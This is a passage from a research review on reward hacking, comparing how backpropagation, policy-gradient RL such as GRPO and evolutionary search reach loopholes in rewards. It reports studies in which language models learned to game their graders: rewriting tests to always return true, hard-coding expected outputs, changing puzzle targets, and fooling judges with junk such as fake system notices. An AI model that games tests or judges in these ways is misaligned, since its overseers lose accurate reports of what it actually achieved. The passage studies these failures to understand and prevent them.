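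Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report an earlier hypothesis that backpropagation is more prone to exploits because it has direct access to the reward's gradient. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, explain that backpropagation follows the reward model's gradient exactly for every image, even where this raises the score without improving the picture. Policy gradient follows it only on average, with noise from random sampling. But they note that both methods estimate the same gradient in expectation if they use the same random denoising process. On that view, the methods differ in noise and the computation they need, but should tend towards the same loopholes.

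*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison at nearly equal reward. The researchers tuned the image generator FLUX with one reward model, HPSv2.1, and had trained annotators rate images for 500 prompts. GenEval is an automatic test of whether an image contains what the prompt describes.

| Generator | Reward | Rated excellent for realism | GenEval | GPU-hours |
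|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.289 | 8.2% | 0.678 | – |
| ReFL (backpropagation) | 0.298 | 5.5% | 0.656 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV (backpropagation) | 0.296 | 8.3% | 0.636 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 0.297 | 5.3% | 0.585 | 480 |

Policy gradient had no advantage here. It scored lowest on realism, though barely below ReFL, dropped the most on GenEval, and took 20 to 30 times as much computing. The figures need some caution because Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two backpropagation methods and were promoting a third.

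Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tuned Stable Diffusion for an aesthetic score on 40 simple animal prompts, with three runs per method. They evaluated DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before the images collapsed. DDPO had raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 6.83, and DRaFT had raised it to 7.22. On a model of human preference not used in training, the original generator scored 0.90, DDPO 0.27 and DRaFT 0.19. The difference between DDPO and DRaFT on this measure is much smaller than the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues attribute DRaFT's decline to "sharp, brittle gradient signals" and DDPO's to a tendency to settle on one kind of image, but these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

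Tighkhorshid and colleagues got better results with policy gradient than with backpropagation. They trained fast generators to imitate slow ones, rewarding similarity between the two images, and gave both methods the same reward, starting point and training budget. They measured quality by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. With a reward that combined four image-comparison models, policy gradient scored 18.6 against 19.8 for backpropagation on small ImageNet pictures, and 26.4 against 29.6 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The ImageNet gap is within the spread between runs, but the COCO gap is well outside it. However, the backpropagation runs used a denoising process without randomness and cut the gradient off before the earliest steps to save memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's gradient. FID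 also doesn't count exploits, and a method can score badly on it just by learning more slowly.

Policy gradient finds loopholes without using the reward's gradient. Hong and colleagues tuned an image generator by reinforcement learning with each of three rewards and with a combination of two of them. Every version produced images with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. The reward models barely penalised these faults. Given 202 pairs of a fault-free image and a faulty one, the human-preference reward scored the fault-free image higher in only 108. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that long training with Flow-GRPO produced grid-like patterns that appeared and disappeared, and suggests that the reward penalised them only weakly.

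Comparing methods at equal training time can mislead, because a slower method may look safer only until it reaches the same reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this for a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original generator. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar exploits.

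Some of backpropagation's reputation for reward hacking may come from which denoising steps developers train. Passing a gradient through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable, so they usually train only the last few steps. Early steps set an image's layout, while late ones set its texture and colour, which several known reward-model biases concern. Shen and colleagues mention a preference for reddish tones in one reward model, purple images in another and overexposed areas in a third. To test the effect of timing, they used their own backpropagation method to train on the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter or all of them. Annotators compared the three resulting images for each of 200 prompts and marked the most over-smoothed, over-saturated or poorly detailed one as hacked. Training on the last quarter alone significantly increased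 the share of hacked images, even though all three versions used the same reward model's gradient.

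## How does reinforcement learning reach a loophole?

Policy gradient found loopholes in the image rewards without using their slopes, and it also works on objectives that have no slope, such as whether a program passes its tests. It follows the slope of the policy's average score instead. A small change to the policy's weights makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely, so the average changes smoothly even if each behaviour can only pass or fail.

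Reinforcement learning can therefore reach an exploit even if the objective doesn't increase gradually towards it. But the policy has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it, and training reinforces an exploit only weakly if the policy rarely produces it.

### The push on a rare behaviour

Suppose that a policy chooses between an honest attempt and an exploit, and that it picks the exploit with probability

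p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a number that training adjusts. This is the two-option case of *softmax*, the rule that language models use to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. The slope of the average reward with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) × (reward for the exploit − reward for the honest attempt)

At p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.001, it is about 0.001, so the push towards the exploit is about 250 times weaker, even though the exploit's reward is the same.

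If the rewards differ by 1 and training follows this slope in very small steps, the exploit takes about 1,013 units of time to go from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5. From p = 0.01 it takes 108 units, and from p = 0.1 only 13. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the starting p, and nearly all of it passes while the exploit is still rare. Someone watching the run would see almost no change for a long time, and then the exploit would quickly become common.

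The training algorithm has to estimate the slope from samples. If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of containing the exploit and each step uses 256 samples, about 77% of steps contain no exploit.

When there are more than two behaviours, the push on each one is

its probability × (its average reward − the policy's average reward)

A behaviour becomes more likely only if it earns more reward than the policy's current average. The same exploit can therefore become more likely under one policy and less likely under another.

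Some forms of reinforcement learning don't depend on sampling in this way. *Value iteration* starts with a complete model of the environment and repeatedly updates the value of every state, so it finds a high-scoring loophole even if an untrained policy would be very unlikely to reach it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to optimise faulty rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. Like exhaustive search, value iteration suits only small problems, because the computer must list every state.

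### Small differences in reward

The push is also proportional to the difference in reward. On the toy landscape, where the loophole scores 1.0 and the intended solution 0.9, a policy choosing between the two gets a tenth of the push it would get if the scores differed by 1. Best-of-n keeps the loophole as soon as it draws it, because only the order of the scores matters.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs. In the two-behaviour example, it is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in reward. When reward variance is low, the policy gradient is almost zero. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes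 this minimum time ten times longer.

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still have low reward variance, because the scores can be close together. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can make policy gradient arbitrarily slow, whereas a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring candidate however small the gaps between scores are.

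One experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences as the true reward. One training run used a version of the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged, so it was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly but had variances of 0.3 to 0.6. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models than under direct training, and sometimes fell.

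Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated slope. In preliminary experiments, it didn't change the trends.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can produce a steep slope for one policy and almost none for another, even when both policies earn the same average true reward. A loophole that a policy almost never samples adds almost nothing to the variance, however high it scores. If another policy samples the loophole often, the loophole may provide most of that policy's slope.

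### Which exploit takes hold first?

When a judge either accepts or rejects each answer, the average reward for an exploit is the rate at which the judge accepts it. The exploit's exposure is this rate times how often the policy produces the exploit. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

Suppose the policy generates 256 responses at each step. Junk pattern A appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern B appears in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

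A: 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step

B: 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2 rewards per step

Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about B, but A collects rewards 2.7 times as fast.

Lyu and colleagues designed their experiment to separate how often a policy produces a junk pattern from how often a judge accepts it. Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, originally produced any of the 14 junk patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a judge that accepted all 14 would have rewarded junk only about once every 36 steps. So they planted the patterns through a short round of fine-tuning, in which junk replaced some of the correct answers. They made three starting policies this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern, while a judge's acceptance rate for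 that pattern stayed the same.

They trained these policies against seven judges for 300 steps. Of the 36 main runs, 33 used planted patterns and three were controls without them. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure, although in five of them it did not have the highest value for either rate alone.

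Exposure also gave a rough estimate of when a pattern would take hold. The first patterns to take hold had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, and the number of steps they needed was nearly inversely proportional to their exposure. On the experimenters' fitted curve, pattern A in the example would take hold after about 90 steps and pattern B after about 240. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in the main runs.

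A judge can be more accurate overall and still be easier to exploit. In one comparison, a judge fine-tuned to check mathematics was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

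The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than a developer would normally let through. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns each, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

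| Exploited first | Rival pattern | Produced | Accepted | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | Claim that unnamed theorems prove it | 2.1% against 0.6% | 61% against 90% | 3.3 against 1.4 |
| Lone opening brace | The words "Thought process:" | 2.5% against 0.7% | 69% against 86% | 4.3 against 1.5 |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | Fake system notice | 1.4% against 1.9% | 90% against 30% | 3.2 against 1.4 |

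In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first, within the range of steps the experimenters had recorded in advance. It always did so in the earlier half of that range, so the curve from the main runs gave somewhat late estimates for these policies.

Blocking a single exploit achieved little. In two runs, the experimenters repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern that had taken hold first. Another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern as before took hold first.

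These results come from one small policy, short training runs and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation shared three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. A larger model may find exploits outside the list of 14, and exposure can be calculated only for patterns that someone has thought to count.

### The average that an exploit has to beat

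Every case of exploitation in this experiment occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, only the run on hard problems showed exploitation. On easy problems, even patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step never became established.

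The judges were no more careless about hard problems, since they accepted junk at the same rate on both sets. The difference came from how GRPO calculates the push. It draws a group of answers to each problem, eight in this case, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

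√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

In a group of eight answers, an exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only answer the judge accepts, but 0.54 if it is one of six. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. It would still have about twice the advantage without the division by the standard deviation, which one variant of GRPO drops.

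Rejected exploits matter too, because they push the pattern's probability down. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, training makes it more likely when the average is 21%, because the pattern is well above it, but less likely when the average is 64%, because the pattern is slightly below it. This would explain why high exposure wasn't enough on easy problems. However, the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

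The average reward also rises as an exploit spreads. Once pattern A fills most groups, the average is close to A's own acceptance rate of 60%, so further training barely reinforces A. Pattern B, which is accepted 90% of the time, is well above that average and can replace A if the policy still produces B occasionally.

The rival had replaced the first pattern by step 300 in three of the four two-pattern runs in which the judge accepted the rival more often. It took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern, although its expected rewards before training were only 0.9 to 1.5 per step. In the fourth run, the rival had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first pattern stayed. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts the first exploit better than the final one, which depends more on the judge's acceptance rate.

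### How well does the starting rate predict the onset?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs. In one version of the task, the model could write its own test function and pass by making it worthless. In another, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the question. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were exploits.

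The policy's initial exploit rate didn't determine the onset. Some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach it. For the same starting policy, the onset also changed with the *curriculum* (the choice and order of problems), the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the error averaged 24%.

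Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two experiments compared different things. Lyu and colleagues compared rival exploits in the same run, where every pattern shares the same problems, learning rate and number of samples. Deng and colleagues compared whole training recipes. Exposure can rank the exploits within a run even if it poorly predicts how long a different recipe will take.

Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem can make an exploit begin earlier, as one would expect if it needs a few hundred rewards to take hold. Lyu and colleagues' runs on easy problems show that an exploit with a high initial rate can still fail to take hold under the wrong conditions.

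Deng and colleagues found that exploits began earlier when training put easy problems first than under many other orders. This result is harder to reconcile with the others, because if exploits gain mostly on hard problems, starting with easy ones should delay them. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with an exploit the policy has already found. This explanation fits the advantage formula, but they didn't test it separately.

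How often an exploit occurs early in training does not always predict whether it will dominate. In the version with visible examples, many early answers passed the examples with an ordinary but faulty program. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. A likely reason is that hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on others, whereas a faulty program passes a single problem by luck.

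Deng and colleagues built a simulator that models this kind of spread. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, and it uses real runs to estimate how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight recipes, with an average error of 11%. They then used its predictions to choose four new problem orders. In real training, these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset. On the problem predicted to influence the others most, the policy had written out the answers for a few particular inputs and returned zero for everything else.

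### Where does the first exploit come from?

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits, but some policies already produce exploits often enough for reinforcement learning to find them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received a puzzle file and a test file and returned edited versions of both. It could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test. The training reward depended mainly on whether the returned test passed.

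Eight models went through reinforcement learning without any preparation, and only two learned to exploit the task. One of them, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles. It always cheated by changing the target and never edited the test. In one example, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts it reached 175, so it changed the target to 175. This exploit differs only slightly from an honest attempt, since the model was already writing an expression in the same file and calculating its value. That may be why the policy produced it often enough for training to reinforce it.

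A related model with 7 billion parameters didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the test to accept anything. The fine-tuned model still cheated on almost no puzzles, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96%, nearly always by making the test return "true" regardless of the answer.

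So the two models found different loopholes in the same objective. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the larger model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do so. But the models also differ in size, which may partly explain why their exploits differ. There is stronger evidence that the cheating itself came from the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same training, the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the highest rate of any version they compared.

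With the fine-tuning set held at 2,000 examples, cheating took off later in three smaller models when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. One of the three ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every level, so more contamination only sped up the rise. The other two also ended up cheating less at 5%. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters hardly ever cheated, despite going through the original contaminated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

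Learning one exploit can also make others more likely. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with some of the tests visible, and used another language model to identify solutions that exploited those tests. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3% before any training to 38%. The model typically cheated by returning fixed values that satisfied the visible tests, a different exploit from the one the puzzle had rewarded. A policy that has learned to exploit one objective may therefore exploit the next objective's loopholes more often from the start of training.

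## What does evolutionary search reach that a gradient does not?

Policy gradient methods can reinforce only what the policy already does. An evolutionary search randomly changes a candidate, which may be a program, a robot's body or a network's weights, and then scores the result. It needs no gradient, and the changed candidate may do something the original never did.

Evolutionary search has two main families. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring individuals. An evolution strategy keeps one centre point and moves it towards the better-scoring of its randomly altered copies, so it responds to the average score of the neighbourhood. The two can end up in different places even when they generate the same copies. One copy that happens to land on a narrow loophole is enough to bring it into a genetic algorithm's population, but barely changes the average that an evolution strategy follows.

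### Jumping a gap

A genetic algorithm usually starts with random candidates, then repeatedly replaces the low scorers with mutated or recombined copies of high-scoring parents. Suppose a parent is at the foot of the intended hill in the isolated version of the toy landscape, and the plateau is 0.1 away across ground that scores 0. A gradient search would climb the hill. If mutation adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, each copy has about a 0.1% chance of landing on the plateau. A generation of 100 copies has a 10% chance of producing at least one hit, and ten generations have a 66% chance. If the plateau is 0.2 away, the chance per generation falls to about 1 in 3,700.

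The population also lets the search explore many basins at once. On the ramped version, a single gradient search reaches the loophole from 30% of random starts. A hundred random candidates have a 96% chance of including one on the plateau or near enough to the top of the ramp to beat the intended solution's 0.9. This first step is random sampling, but later generations can climb from the best samples.

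### Did the surprising cases have ramps?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. The accounts rarely describe the intermediate candidates, so we have to infer from how the score worked whether a ramp existed.

One search evolved programs to match a target output stored in text files, with a fitness function that measured the difference between each program's output and the target. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test gave a perfect score when it had nothing to compare the output with. There was probably no gradual rise in score leading to this loophole, because a program gains nothing from nearly deleting a file.

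The deletion also gave every other program a perfect score, so the program responsible scored no higher than the others, and selection could no longer favour good programs over bad ones. GRPO would have stalled too, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Gentle braking scored well because it put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. But if the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfect landing. The gradient probably led away from this loophole, because a slightly larger force worsened the score until the number overflowed. The evolutionary search found the overflow almost immediately, which suggests that many random controllers already produced enormous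 forces. If so, random sampling would have found the loophole too.

A candidate's encoding can also let a small mutation produce a large jump in behaviour. In a student competition, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that chose its moves through units with an exponential output, so a modest change in its weights could shift a move very far. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include these faraway moves, ran out of memory and forfeited. With a linear output, the same mutations would have shifted the moves much less. Language models can make another kind of large jump when they rewrite code. AlphaEvolve uses them to mutate programs, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in that system.

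Gradual development seems more likely for the exploit in Karl Sims's work on simulated swimming creatures. His simulator calculated their motion in short steps, and its errors could build up when body parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. If a slightly faster twitch gave slightly more speed, evolution could have reached the exploit through small improvements, and a gradient method could have done the same, given some way to estimate the slope.

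So only the first three cases look like exploits that a gradient would miss, and blind variation explains them better than anything specific to evolution. In another account, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many robots got there by spinning instead of steering in the textbook way. Spinning was a legitimate solution, but it was also much easier to find because it filled an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and filled a tiny part.

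Lehman, Clune and colleagues built the collection by asking for stories on mailing lists and choosing what they called a "greatest hits" selection from the 90 submissions. Nobody counted the searches that found no loophole, and the selection probably favours sudden jumps because they make better stories than slow climbs. The accounts show that evolution can cross a gap, but not how often it does so or whether another method would have done the same on the same objective.

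### What an evolution strategy maximises

An evolution strategy makes N copies of its centre point x, adds random noise to each and scores them. In its basic form, it maximises the average score of such copies:

J(x) = E[f(x + s × ε)]

Here f is the objective, ε is standard normal noise and s sets the size of the perturbations. To get the slope of J, write the average as an integral over the perturbed points z:

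J(x) = ∫ f(z) × p(z) dz

where p is the normal density with centre x and standard deviation s. Moving x changes how likely the copies are to land on each point, but not the score of any point. The derivative of p(z) with respect to x is p(z) × (z − x)/s², and z − x equals s × ε, so

∇J(x) = E[f(x + s × ε) × ε] / s

Replacing the expectation with an average over the N copies gives the update:

new x = x + η × (1/(N × s)) × Σ f(x + s × εᵢ) × εᵢ

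The algorithm moves the centre in the direction of each copy's noise, in proportion to that copy's score. It usually subtracts the average score first or replaces scores with ranks. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) points out that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates its slope in the same way. The evolution strategy, however, puts the randomness in the weights instead of the actions.

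Averaging makes narrow peaks hard to detect. With s = 0.05 and the centre in the middle of the isolated plateau, only 0.8% of copies land on it, so J is about 0.008. The table compares this with wider loopholes and with the intended hill, assuming the hill is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Centre of the search | Its own score | Average score of its copies |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the intended hill | 0.9 | 0.80 |
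| Loophole 0.001 wide | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| Loophole 0.01 wide | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Loophole 0.1 wide | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Loophole 0.2 wide | 1.0 | 0.95 |

A genetic algorithm would rank all four loopholes above the intended solution. The average ranks only the widest one above it, and a loophole about 0.13 wide would tie with the intended solution. The average's ranking depends on the loophole's width relative to s. If s is only 0.0002, about 99% of the copies stay on the original plateau, so averaging no longer offers protection.

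An evolution strategy is still a local search, so a ramp can lead it to a bad solution even when the search doesn't reach the top. Suppose the ramp rises from 0 to 1 on one side of the plateau and the score drops to 0 on the other. With s = 0.05, the centre stops about 0.07 short of the plateau, because moving closer would send too many copies past the plateau's far edge. The point where it stops scores 0.77, which is less than the intended solution scores, and doesn't meet the intended goal.

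### Crossing gaps and avoiding narrow paths

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated these effects on two-dimensional landscapes. They compared an evolution strategy with *finite differences*, which estimates the slope at a point by making tiny changes around it.

On one landscape, the score rose along a path that kept narrowing. Finite differences followed it to the end, but an evolution strategy with s = 0.12 stalled when too many of its copies fell off the sides. On another, a strip with a score of zero interrupted the climb. Finite differences stopped at the strip, but an evolution strategy with s = 0.18 crossed it because some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well. When the experimenters removed the good region beyond the strip, the evolution strategy stayed on the near side. Finite differences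 could also cross with enough momentum, which carries a search on in its previous direction, but it then crossed even when the far side was empty. Lehman, Chen and colleagues note that a genetic algorithm's population could also cross, but only when there was a good region to reach.

A third landscape had a ring of high scores around a hole that scored zero. With s = 0.16, the evolution strategy placed its centre in the hole, because that put the most copies on the ring. Using the centre as the final design would give one of the worst candidates nearby.

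*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that evolution strategies and finite differences agree when there are enough perturbed copies. A finite-difference estimate subtracts the centre's score from each copy's score. The random perturbations average to zero, so with enough copies the subtraction doesn't change the estimate. The proof uses perturbations of the same size for both methods, so both estimate the slope of the smoothed score. This doesn't conflict with the experiments, which used tiny steps for finite differences.

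Lehman, Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient method called TRPO. They made random changes to the weights of networks that walked about equally well. The evolution strategy's networks were much more robust to these changes than the others. The genetic algorithm used the same kind of mutation, so part of the difference probably comes from the evolution strategy rewarding a population's average performance instead of an individual's. The genetic algorithm's mutations were also much smaller, which could have contributed.

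A network can be robust to changed weights and still miss the intended goal, and an evolution strategy found one of the best-known exploits in an Atari game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks with about 1.7 million weights to play Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In one of three five-hour runs, the network learned to finish the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on to the next. The platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million as the player hopped about, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. The search also found that the player could lure an enemy off the edge by jumping with it. This earned points without costing a life, so the network could repeat it indefinitely.

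These exploits show that averaging over perturbed weights doesn't rule out loopholes, but they are weaker evidence that the loopholes were broad. Nobody measured how far the weights could change before the million-point exploit stopped working. The algorithm also averaged only the 50 best of the 798 copies it made at each step, giving higher-ranked copies more weight. Its weighting formula gave the best copy about 8% of the update, compared with 0.13% if all 798 had counted equally. A minority of copies that found the bug could therefore steer the search even if most copies missed it.

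Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran OpenAI's evolution strategy, which uses the ranks of all the copies. Its best Q*bert run averaged 12,775 points, far below the exploit's score. With three runs of each algorithm, that difference could easily be due to chance. Although the exploit survived changes to the weights, it failed in 22 of 30 evaluation games that differed only in their starting conditions.

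### Training a language model to give short answers

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on an objective with an obvious loophole. They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions more briefly. The reward depended only on how close the response's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For a question that asked for a primary colour, the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the top reward.

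They ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations. Some GRPO runs included a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but no evolution strategy runs did. The averages in the first two rows of the table exclude the runs that used the loophole.

| Method and setting | Average reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.86 | in some runs |
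| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | in some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | none |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | none |
| Evolution strategy, s = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 | none |
| Evolution strategy, s = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 | none |

With a weak penalty or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although its average rewards were similar to those of the GRPO runs that did not exploit the reward.

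Qiu and colleagues don't say how many GRPO runs produced nonsense. The table covers eight runs of the evolution strategy, so even if the strategy used the loophole in a quarter of runs on average, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no cases. The table's other columns are hard to interpret because they leave out the runs that exploited the loophole. GRPO seems to have moved less far from the original model without a penalty than with one, but the runs that moved furthest may be missing from the average.

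One explanation Qiu and colleagues give is that an evolution strategy optimises a whole distribution of solutions, and an exploit rarely has good solutions all around it. This is the argument from the toy landscape, and it is plausible for an exploit that needs precise weights. But this loophole doesn't seem to need them. Any string of the right length scores well, so a perturbed model could print different nonsense and still earn the reward. A direct test would be to randomly change the weights of a GRPO model that prints nonsense and see whether its reward falls faster than an honest model's. Qiu and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say their broader hypothesis about smoothing still needs direct evidence.

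They also suggest that GRPO is more likely to come across an exploit because it samples every token at random. This explanation fits the earlier results on exposure better, and it points to a confound. During training, the evolution strategy used *greedy decoding*, always picking the most likely next token. If the original model gives a nonsense answer 1% of the time, thirty sampled answers have a 26% chance of including at least one, which GRPO can then reinforce. With greedy decoding, nonsense appears only if a change to the weights makes its tokens the most likely at each step. The evolution strategy may therefore have avoided the exploit because its copies never produced it, rather than because smoothing suppressed it.

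Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would score the perturbed models on sampled answers instead of greedy ones. The other would start from a model that already prefers nonsense on some questions, so that the exploit is available to both methods from the first step. If the evolution strategy still moved away from the exploit, the case for smoothing would be much stronger.

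### Replies to the comparison

No one seems to have independently repeated the short-answer experiment. The replies published in 2026 are mainly about accuracy, forgetting and the position of the solutions in weight space, but they still affect how much confidence the original result deserves.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. It trained a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle on which Khalifa and colleagues based their cheating experiment. Qiu and colleagues had reported accuracies of 37.3% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO. The evaluations may have differed, but Qiu and colleagues' GRPO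 runs could also have been poorly tuned, even though they searched over settings for each model. If so, their GRPO runs on the short-answer task may not be typical of GRPO either.

Abdi and colleagues also measured how training on Countdown affected accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under the evolution strategy, accuracy fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off, while under GRPO it stayed stable. The evolution strategy changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO did. Forgetting doesn't raise the score, so it isn't an exploit, but the objective doesn't penalise it either. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, *Overcoming forgetting in LLM fine-tuning with evolution strategies*.

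Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer an explanation for the large changes. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, and the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. They argue that most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the task. The evolution strategy gets no useful signal along these directions, so it drifts at random. Their formula for the distance covered is

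distance = η × √(d × T / N)

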